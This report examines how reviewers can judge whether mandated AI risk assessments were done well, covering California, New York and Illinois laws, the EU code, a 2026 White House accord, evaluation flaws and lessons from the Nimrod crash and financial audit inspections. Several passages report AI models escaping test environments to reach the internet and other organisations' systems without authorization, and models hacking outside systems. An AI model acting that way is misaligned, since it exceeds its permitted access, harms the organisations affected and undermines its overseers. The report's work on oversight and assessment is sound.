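# Judging whether mandated AI risk assessments were done well

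## What are AI developers required to do, and what would doing it well mean?

Developers, meaning here companies that train and release the most capable AI models, have a growing set of duties. They have to assess the risks of a new model before release, publish an account of their method and report certain failures afterwards. California, New York and Illinois have put duties of this kind into law. The European Union has a detailed code of practice attached to its AI Act, and in September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anyone with access to the files can confirm that a developer carried out an assessment, but finding out whether it was done well takes far more work, and the laws, the code and the accord differ in how far they require anyone to do that work.

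Risk assessment means finding out what harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is and whether the safeguards are enough. For biological weapons, the assessors first decide whom they are worried about, since a hobbyist and a trained microbiologist need different help. They then measure how much the model adds to what that person could get from textbooks and a search engine, and judge whether refusals, filters and account monitoring would stop the attempt. Their judgment often fills a few pages of a longer document that accompanies the release, and it rests on dozens of choices that readers of the document never see.

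Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Testers might present a forbidden request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking pieces or automatically search through thousands of phrasings. A successful attack proves a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the model may be robust or the testers may have lacked time, skill or access.

An incident review is an inquiry, after a failure, into what happened, why, and what should change. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four recent cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Reviewing such a case also checks the earlier risk assessment, because it shows whether the assessors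 foresaw the failure.

### Doing the work and reaching a result

A procedural obligation is a duty to carry out a process, whatever the outcome, while a substantive obligation is a duty to reach a particular result. For example, a restaurant may have a procedural obligation to keep a temperature log for its refrigerator and a substantive obligation to keep the refrigerator below five degrees. An inspector can check the log by reading it, but needs a thermometer to check the refrigerator.

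Nobody can measure the risk that a model will help kill people, which largely explains why legislators have relied on procedural requirements. In June 2025, for example, New York's legislature passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act replaced that ban with publication and reporting duties. A law can also combine procedure with a limit on risk by requiring developers to comply with the limits they publish. Those limits then have legal force, but the developers choose where to set them.

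A conformity check establishes whether a required process took place and covered the required items. A quality review establishes whether the process could find the risks and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone who does the judging, whether an auditor, evaluator, regulator or treaty inspector.

Some vocabulary comes from accounting. In an audit, an independent examiner compares what an organisation did or stated with a set of criteria and reports the outcome. In certification, an outside body attests that a product, process or management system conforms to a standard. Auditors also distinguish between two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and state that in their opinion the organisation's statement is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*,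 they do less, mostly interviews and plausibility checks, and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the organisation's statement is wrong.

Both levels of assurance describe confidence in an answer but don't improve the criteria behind it. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a company followed its testing policy exactly, even if the policy is useless.

### The instruments

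| Instrument | Force | Outside checker | What the checker has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit duty; the attorney general can sue | Whether the developer published a framework, kept to it and avoided materially false statements |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No audit duty; a state office supervises | Much the same as in California |
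| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Independent auditor, every year | Whether the developer "substantially complied" |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary route to showing compliance with the binding AI Act | The Commission's AI Office; in many cases also independent evaluators | Whether evaluations were rigorous and the remaining risks acceptable |
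| White House Accord | Voluntary | External auditor or evaluator | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate "as intended" |

California's law set the pattern for the other two states. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they identify, measure and limit severe risks. They must also publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new model. New York's act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In both states, officials have to look for breaches themselves, and they would be checking whether developers conformed to the requirements.

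The EU code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers quality in much more detail. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter undertake to run evaluations that match the state of the art and are rigorous enough that the results hold outside the test and others could reproduce them. They must put serious effort into elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do), at least as much as a realistic attacker would. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify those criteria and may go ahead only with a model that meets them. They also regularly review whether they kept to their framework and whether it is adequate. Reviewing adequacy is rare in this field, but the developer does the reviewing, so an independent verdict depends on how the AI Office judges the documents. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying act only since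 August 2026.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is much shorter. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.) Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, under the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

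- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees to the repairs

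Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the external auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", where the company decides what is intended. Auditors of computer systems routinely distinguish whether a control is well designed from whether it operates as designed. A filter that blocks a list of fifty dangerous phrases can run without a fault all year while users get the same information with other phrases. The accord's wording covers whether the filter runs properly but not whether the list was well chosen. Yet its signatories also state that the four layers will give the public confidence that *the technology* operates as intended, which is a much broader claim.

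The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, though the signatories concede that governments may later codify the steps. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to engage external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, the auditors seem due to be hired before the standards they would apply are ready.

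### What an Illinois auditor may conclude

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the only one of the three state laws that requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the developer's own internal use.

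The word "approaches" gives developers latitude. A developer must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but no provision sets where a threshold should lie or how demanding the test for it must be. A developer with lenient thresholds and undemanding tests can satisfy the section if it addresses all ten matters and then does what it wrote.

Each year an outside auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations with the reasons for them and any recommendations, and assess internal controls in detail. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially" or "material". It referred auditors to generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for accounting but are not yet settled for reviews of AI risk assessments.

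No clause calls for the auditor's report to judge whether the framework itself is poor. The report's recommendations concern ways of "ensuring compliance", so they are suggestions for following the framework more faithfully. The assessment of internal controls leaves more room for criticism of the framework, because an auditor could argue that a release decision based on a weak test is a defective control. But the legislature's only example in that clause is the appointment and empowerment of senior staff, which suggests that the clause concerns management structure rather than test design.

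Section 17 gives auditors a better basis for commenting on the quality of the science. It lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, if one comes to exist, but only if that regime requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. An audit of an assessment is broader than an audit of compliance, so an auditor could cite this passage as evidence of what the Illinois General Assembly thought it was requiring. This evidence is thin, and a developer's lawyers would answer that the operative section uses narrower wording. Still, nothing in the act forbids an auditor from volunteering an opinion on quality.

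The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The grounds include failing to publish a compliant document, failing to have the audit done, failing to report a critical incident, making a materially false statement and breaching one's own framework. Neither a weak framework nor an unfavourable audit is in itself a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises to have outside biologists test every model with its safeguards switched off risks a fine if it tests even one model without them, while a competitor that promises "appropriate evaluations" risks very little.

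Developers also have some incentive to keep their promises strict. Frameworks are public, so researchers and customers can compare them, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. This makes it hard to quietly replace a strict promise with a vague one. It is unclear whether the risk of embarrassment is enough to stop developers from weakening their promises.

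One further clause of the act could lead a court to judge the quality of an assessment. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts any statement that a developer made "in good faith" and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely but wrongly called its model safe is therefore protected only if the statement was also reasonable, and a court could hardly decide that without looking at the tests behind it. The court would consider this only if the attorney general sued after the statement had turned out to be false or misleading, and the act assigns the annual auditor no role in the judgment.

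### Four questions, and a test that fails two of them

These instruments become easier to compare if one separates four questions that a reviewer might put to any assessment:

1. Did the developer carry out the process?
2. Did the process cover the required items?
3. Could it have found the risk?
4. Did it change a decision?

A reviewer can establish whether the developer carried out the process from dated logs, contracts and interviews, and can check coverage by comparing the report with a checklist. To judge whether the process could have found the risk, the reviewer needs to understand the test and preferably rerun some of it. Minutes, emails and launch schedules provide evidence of the effect on decisions.

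In an invented example, a developer's framework commits it to test each new model for "expert-level assistance" with biological weapons, a phrase that also appears in the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk. The framework sets the threshold at 60%, the average score of human experts on a set of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions. Before release, the team tests the model, which answers 82 questions correctly, or 41%. Contractors spend two weeks on red-teaming and find nothing alarming. In its report, the developer names the threshold, the score, the safeguards and the contractors, and concludes that the model falls well short of expert level. It publishes a summary on the day of release.

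The developer followed the process, and the report covers every required item. But a reviewer who reads the logs finds that the team tested the public version of the model, which refuses dangerous requests. The model refused 70 of the 200 questions, and the scoring program counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Of the 130 questions the model did answer, it got 82 right, or 63%, which is above the expert average. That isn't a fair estimate of its ability either, since the questions it refused may have been harder. But the reported 41% combines gaps in the model's knowledge with refusals, and anyone who finds a way around the refusals can get the knowledge. The team also gave the model only one attempt per question and no software tools, although paying customers would have tools from the first day. A highly dangerous model could have produced the same reassuring score under these conditions.

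The reviewer then looks at the release and finds that the company had announced the launch date three weeks before testing began, and that the engineers had already frozen the safeguards. The release committee's minutes record the result as "noted". Nobody had written down what would happen at a score of 65%.

That last detail matters more than the fact that the launch went ahead, because a sound test that finds nothing wrong should also leave the decision unchanged. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether a different result would have led to a different decision, and look for evidence such as a written rule, a person with authority to stop the launch, or earlier launches that the company delayed or altered. Sometimes the evidence suggests that it would not have. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models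 began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, someone inside the company had found the risk, but the finding did not change the company's decisions.

The hypothetical developer would probably do well under SB 315. It wrote a framework, followed it and published the summary, so an auditor could accurately report substantial compliance. If the developer had promised in its framework to test with refusals switched off, the same test would be a breach. Under the EU code, the developer would fall short whatever its framework contained, because its team put far less effort into elicitation than the code requires.

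### Two ways for a procedure to come loose

Sociologists call this kind of failure decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from daily work. In its original form, decoupling is a gap between policy and practice. An example is a developer whose framework promises to consult outside biologists but whose team never does.

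In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another gap, between means and ends. People follow the procedure, often conscientiously and at real expense, but it has little to do with the goal it is supposed to serve. The team with the 200 questions had this problem, even though nobody lied or skipped a step.

An auditor who compares logs with promises will notice the missing biologists but will find no fault with the 200 questions, because there the logs match the promises. Bromley and Powell also argued that outside pressure for accountability makes the gap between policy and practice harder to maintain, and pushes organisations towards the gap between means and ends. If AI developers respond in the same way, annual compliance audits would lead fewer of them to skip their tests and more of them to run, as promised, tests that could not have found anything.

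## What separates a sound AI risk assessment from a weak one?

A reviewer has to check each part of an assessment, from the initial list of risks to the final release decision, to recognise a test that could not have found anything. Three recent papers show how well developers handle most of these parts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies that standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI.

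### Seven things to examine

A reviewer reads the list of risks mainly to see what is missing. Most of the twelve frameworks cover between two and four areas, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Only three developers scored above 10% for explaining why they had left other risks out. Cohere said it rejected nuclear and radiological risks and AI that copies itself because it considered the studies of them methodologically immature. Giving a reason, even a poor one, lets a reviewer challenge the decision to leave a risk out. All twelve developers scored 10% or less for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

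Each test then has to measure the danger it is meant to represent. The reviewer needs to know who the imagined attacker is, which step the model would help with and why the test is a fair proxy for that step, and should read some of the questions. Anthropic reported a result on 33 private questions about biological weapons without publishing an example, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning. The July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, quotes one of its expert graders as saying that the reasoning linking a test to the risk "is usually absent".

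An assessment can miss a danger because of how its test questions are formatted or what the scores are compared with. OpenAI gave o3 a virology troubleshooting test that required picking one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran both models on a harder version that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken one of the six in the harder format.

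A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. To judge this effort, known as elicitation, a reviewer compares the prompts, number of attempts, tools, time and computing limits and any extra training with what a realistic attacker could manage. McCaslin and colleagues include a made-up example report in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, longer limits and the best of five attempts. If a real report showed these results, a reviewer would want to know why the testers stopped there, since the score was still rising. None of the three reports from 2025 described elicitation in full. Developers may fear that publishing the details would help attackers or competitors, so the STREAM standard lets them show the details to an independent party who publicly vouches for them.

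Thresholds constrain a developer only if it set them before seeing the scores. The reviewer looks for a dated document, preferably one filed with an outside party, that specifies which score would rule out a dangerous ability and which would trigger more testing. Reed and colleagues found that no developer had stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The reviewer also compares versions of a framework to see whether the thresholds changed. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them.

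The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that companies also differ in how much harm their thresholds require. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's catastrophic events start at just over a hundred deaths or $1 billion. The state laws start at just over fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. OpenAI could therefore truthfully report that a model poses no risk of severe harm even if the model might cause a catastrophe as Illinois law defines it.

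Uncertainty is the easiest of the seven to check, because much of it is arithmetic. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The invented developer in the previous section had a model that answered 82 of 130 questions correctly, or 63%. The margin is about 8 points either way, so the model's true score could be above or below the experts' 60%. With 33 questions and a score near 50%, the margin is 17 points. These margins cover only the chance involved in which questions were on the test, not whether the test is relevant. Averages can also mislead, because one dangerous answer may be enough for an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the best run alongside the mean.

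To judge safeguards, a reviewer needs separate results for what the model can do with its safeguards off and how well the safeguards withstand attack. The report should name the safeguards that were active in each test, count the refusals and state how many hours people spent trying to get around them. How many failed attacks it takes to support a claim of robustness is a separate statistical problem. Frameworks often give little detail about safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework refers to safety training and filters but doesn't explain how the company triggers, adjusts or evaluates them against its thresholds.

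Finally, the results must be able to reach the people who decide on the release. A reviewer checks how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, whether anyone recorded a disagreement, and who could block the release. In July 2026, the institute recommended ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, so a reviewer cannot predict their decisions from the test results alone.

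### Attacking a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer claims that a model will not enable a novice to build a biological weapon. The argument might be that novices fail at laboratory work, that a model could change this only if it were good at troubleshooting, and that this model is not. The evidence is a set of test scores. Stelling and colleagues call this an inability argument. If the model does have the ability, the developer can argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument).

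A reviewer attacks the case by supposing that the claim is false and asking how the evidence could still look the way it does. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities. The scores may be right, but novices could get past their troubleshooting problems another way. The claim may also be true but too narrow, if the model would help a trained biologist and the developer never considered that kind of user.

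A real example is the review by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR had access to some non-public material and attacked the case at several points:

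- The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.
- Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
- The argument concerned full automation, so it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before then.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have passed the report. Anthropic could then have used the same weak survey for its next model, for which the conclusion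 might be wrong.

### The Nimrod

Safety cases are much older than modern AI, and people learned long ago that they can become mere paperwork. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The contractor BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work had taken four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

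Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in October 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He found that if the people involved had prepared it with proper care, they would have identified the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that they widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so preparing the case became a box-ticking exercise.

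Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights another of his descriptions, of the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise. The people who prepared the case dug up old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. The ministry had contracted out the work and accepted it with little challenge. Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked the questions that might have exposed the errors.

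A conformity check would have found a completed document, a qualified contractor and an independent adviser. A quality reviewer would have asked which hazards the assessors had discovered by doing the analysis and what they had changed as a result, because people who already believe they know the answer tend to collect support for it.

A track record is evidence, and METR relied partly on one, but it covers only the conditions that have occurred. The Nimrod fleet flew safely for thirty years despite a dormant fire risk. When a previous AI model has caused no disaster, its developer is tempted to infer that the next one is safe, even though a new model has at most a few months of history and often differs from its predecessor in the very abilities that worry people.

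*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than concluding that they were useless. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including that one.

### The scoring tools

Graders of environmental impact statements have used checklists for decades, and AI researchers have begun to build their own. Jide Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed an early one in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Two criteria concern whether the framework would work, judged by how credible it is that following it would keep risks acceptable and how robust it is to surprises. Three concern whether the company will follow it, and the last two concern whether outsiders can check. Experts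 grade each criterion in six tiers from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They can use a survey, an audit with access to confidential material, or a Delphi study, in which they grade, discuss one another's reasons and grade again.

Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks, and they acknowledge several weaknesses in their rubric. The criteria are hard to measure objectively and need scarce expertise, the list is probably incomplete, and graders may struggle to tell neighbouring tiers apart. A poor grade doesn't show a company what to write instead. The criteria are also unweighted, although a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for five As elsewhere. Alaga and colleagues therefore advise against a single overall grade. For anyone who wants one anyway, they sketch a formula that multiplies the scores for effectiveness, adherence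 and outside assurance, so that a very low score for any one of them makes the overall score low.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework one of seven marks between 0% and 100% on each criterion. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

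Frameworks change quickly, so such scores can soon go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a version from May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the substantially rewritten version that replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

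STREAM scores reports of tests that developers have actually run, rather than the promises in their frameworks. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. In the three reports from spring 2025, completeness varied even within one document. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. Combining the best practice from all three reports, as SaferAI did with frameworks, would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully. Reed and colleagues had chosen companies with unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably further behind.

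Such omissions also occur outside tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a 2026 project that collects published AI test results of all kinds, finds that 78% of those results leave out at least one set-up detail needed to repeat the test.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* comes closest to grading the assessments themselves. Seven experts read what companies have published and their answers to a survey, then grade the companies on six subjects, one of which is how they assess the risks of their current models. Most of the risk assessment grades fell between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

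| Company | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

The fall is hard to interpret. The companies may have done worse work, or the experts may have held more dangerous models to a higher standard. The panel also gained a member, not every expert grades every subject, and each expert decides how to weight the six indicators behind the grade.

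### Can the scores be trusted?

A score is of little use to a regulator if it depends on who gave it, and the published exercises provide only weak evidence about whether different scorers would agree. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the first marks in three areas and a second in the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed all the marks for consistency, but this was not an independent test because they could see the existing marks. McCaslin and colleagues had five people try a draft of STREAM on two reports and clarified the wording in response. Reed and colleagues did better, since two analysts scored most of the tests independently. They then settled their differences in discussion, with a majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies to object. This process makes the final scores defensible, but it doesn't show how often two unconnected scorers would agree. Under STREAM, developers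 who use human graders should report how far the graders agreed. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they vary.

Different tools also rank the companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta just above Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), while AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard, scored it well below (5% to 20%). Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because they scored only the text of the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also counted research and model reports. This explanation is reasonable, but a politician who quotes a single ranking may not know what it covers.

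Developers can write to a rubric. SaferAI gives "we will" a higher mark than "we may consider", so a company can raise its score by changing the wording, although it risks a penalty where the law punishes broken promises. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. This doesn't prove favouritism, since advice from the people who devised the criteria should help any company meet them. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) used SaferAI's criteria and gave xAI 5% for identifying risks. SaferAI's later paper gave it 22%, after xAI had published its final framework. Some of the gain may reflect real analysis, because xAI was one of only two companies that SaferAI singled out for describing how threats could unfold. But xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had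 promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM harder to satisfy with empty prose. A developer has to give specifics, such as the question-writers' experience and whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, rather than a general description of how a test was made. Those details are hard to supply if nobody did the work. But McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a highly flawed test can still comply if the developer reports it fully enough for others to see the flaws. SaferAI likewise checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a company can earn marks for a threshold that it has set too high to catch anything. The GovAI rubric directly covers whether a framework would work, but graders have to rely most on their own judgment for that part.

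None of these tools can show from a document alone that the work behind it was done well. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and a careful developer that publishes little will score below a careless one that publishes a lot. A reviewer with access to the underlying work can use the scores to decide where to start, for example by asking for the logs when a refusal count is missing.

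### The reply that the field is young

Developers can fairly object that SaferAI grades them against practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, calling their criteria aspirational and accepting that low scores may be natural at this stage.

The objection is much more convincing for risk analysis than for governance. Risk analysis includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and turning that into measurable thresholds. Even a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 28% on it. No developer has a good answer that the rest could copy, so a low mark reflects the state of the science as much as the company. In governance, the combined framework would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the median mark for having an executive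 in charge of risk was also zero, though neither practice depends on advances in AI research.

There is good reason not to treat the overall 51% as a pass mark. It combines practices from different companies, no company has shown that it can do everything on the list at once, and small developers may lack the staff. But these are weak excuses for a company that stays at 18%, because each practice it is missing is already in some competitor's framework.

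The field's youth can also be a reason to demand more. Older industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn in the same way. How far this justifies stricter standards depends on how likely such harms are, which nobody can yet measure. Much of what STREAM requires is less contentious because the developer already has the information, such as how many questions the test contained, how often the team ran it and which safeguards were switched on. McCaslin and colleagues drafted example answers and found that many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

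## What did inspections of financial audits find?

Reviewers who want to check the work behind a document can learn from financial auditing, where official inspectors have examined completed audit files for more than twenty years. American audit firms used to regulate themselves, mainly through peer review. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. In 2024 its staff inspected 171 firms and read parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

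### How an inspection works

Inspectors choose which audits to inspect, and the firm has no influence over the choice, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. At firms they inspect every year, they choose roughly three quarters of these audits for their risk, for example because the client has just merged with another company or owns assets that are hard to value. They choose most of the rest at random. Within each audit they review only a few areas, usually those where a mistake is likely or would be large, such as revenue. They also review some routine areas, which they vary from year to year, to see how auditors handle the parts that rarely get attention. In 2024 they found a deficiency in 10% of these routine areas.

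For each area, the inspectors read the working papers, where the auditors record what they tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. The inspectors are experienced former auditors, and their fieldwork on one audit takes about a week, according to Aobdia's working paper *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, which uses the PCAOB's confidential data. Auditors have had 45 days after releasing their opinion to assemble the final file. The PCAOB is cutting this to 14 days, partly to leave less opportunity for improper changes.

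If something seems to be missing, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and look at more papers. If they still have doubts, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply. The firm later gets 30 days to contest a draft of the report. The published version names the audit firm but identifies the client only by a label such as "Issuer A".

Part I.A of the report covers the most serious findings, where the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". Part I.B covers lesser breaches of the auditing rules, and Part I.C covers breaches of the rules on auditors' independence. Any criticism of the firm's system of quality control stays confidential if the firm deals with it within 12 months.

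The 2024 update gives many examples of deficient work, including two kinds of test that would count as done on a checklist. Some auditors used software to check whether recorded revenue rose and fell with related figures, noticed that some of the data had nothing to do with revenue, and did not consider what this meant for their test. Others tested a company's internal control partway through the year but did not check, even by asking, whether it still worked in December.

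A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it, and that investors could not rely on the opinion when they read it. The accounts themselves may still be correct. Inspectors usually can't tell, because they see what the auditor kept and what the company published but have no direct access to the company's own books. The audit firm often does more work after the inspection. Sometimes this confirms the opinion, and sometimes it uncovers an error and the company has to restate its accounts (correct and republish them).

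### Wirecard's missing bank confirmation

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how much can go undetected when there is a gap in the audit evidence. One of the most basic procedures in auditing is to confirm a bank balance directly with the bank, so that the client has no chance to alter the answer.

Wirecard claimed to have large sums in Asian accounts managed by a trustee. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that its auditor, EY, had not checked directly with a Singapore bank between 2016 and 2018 that the money was there, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY approved the accounts each year. In the spring of 2020, another firm, KPMG, conducted a special investigation and could not get adequate proof of the balances. That June, two Philippine banks that supposedly held €1.9 billion said the documents were false. Wirecard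 conceded the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

An inspector reading the 2016 audit file could not have known that the money was missing, but could have seen that the confirmation came from the wrong party. Under the PCAOB's definition, that would probably have been enough for a Part I.A finding, up to three years before the collapse. A reviewer of an AI risk assessment can similarly ask whether test scores came directly from the system that ran the test or from a summary prepared by someone at the company.

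### How often audits fell short

The table gives the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency, by year of inspection. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The last row comes from an annual survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which asks its members about the six largest global audit networks and uses a similar definition of a serious finding.

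| Audit firms | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO and Grant Thornton | – | 70% | 54% | 34% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 51% | 53% | 52% | – |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | – | 67% | 61% | – |
| All firms the PCAOB inspected | 40% | 46% | 39% | – |
| IFIAR survey, six global networks | 26% | 32% | 34% | 35% |

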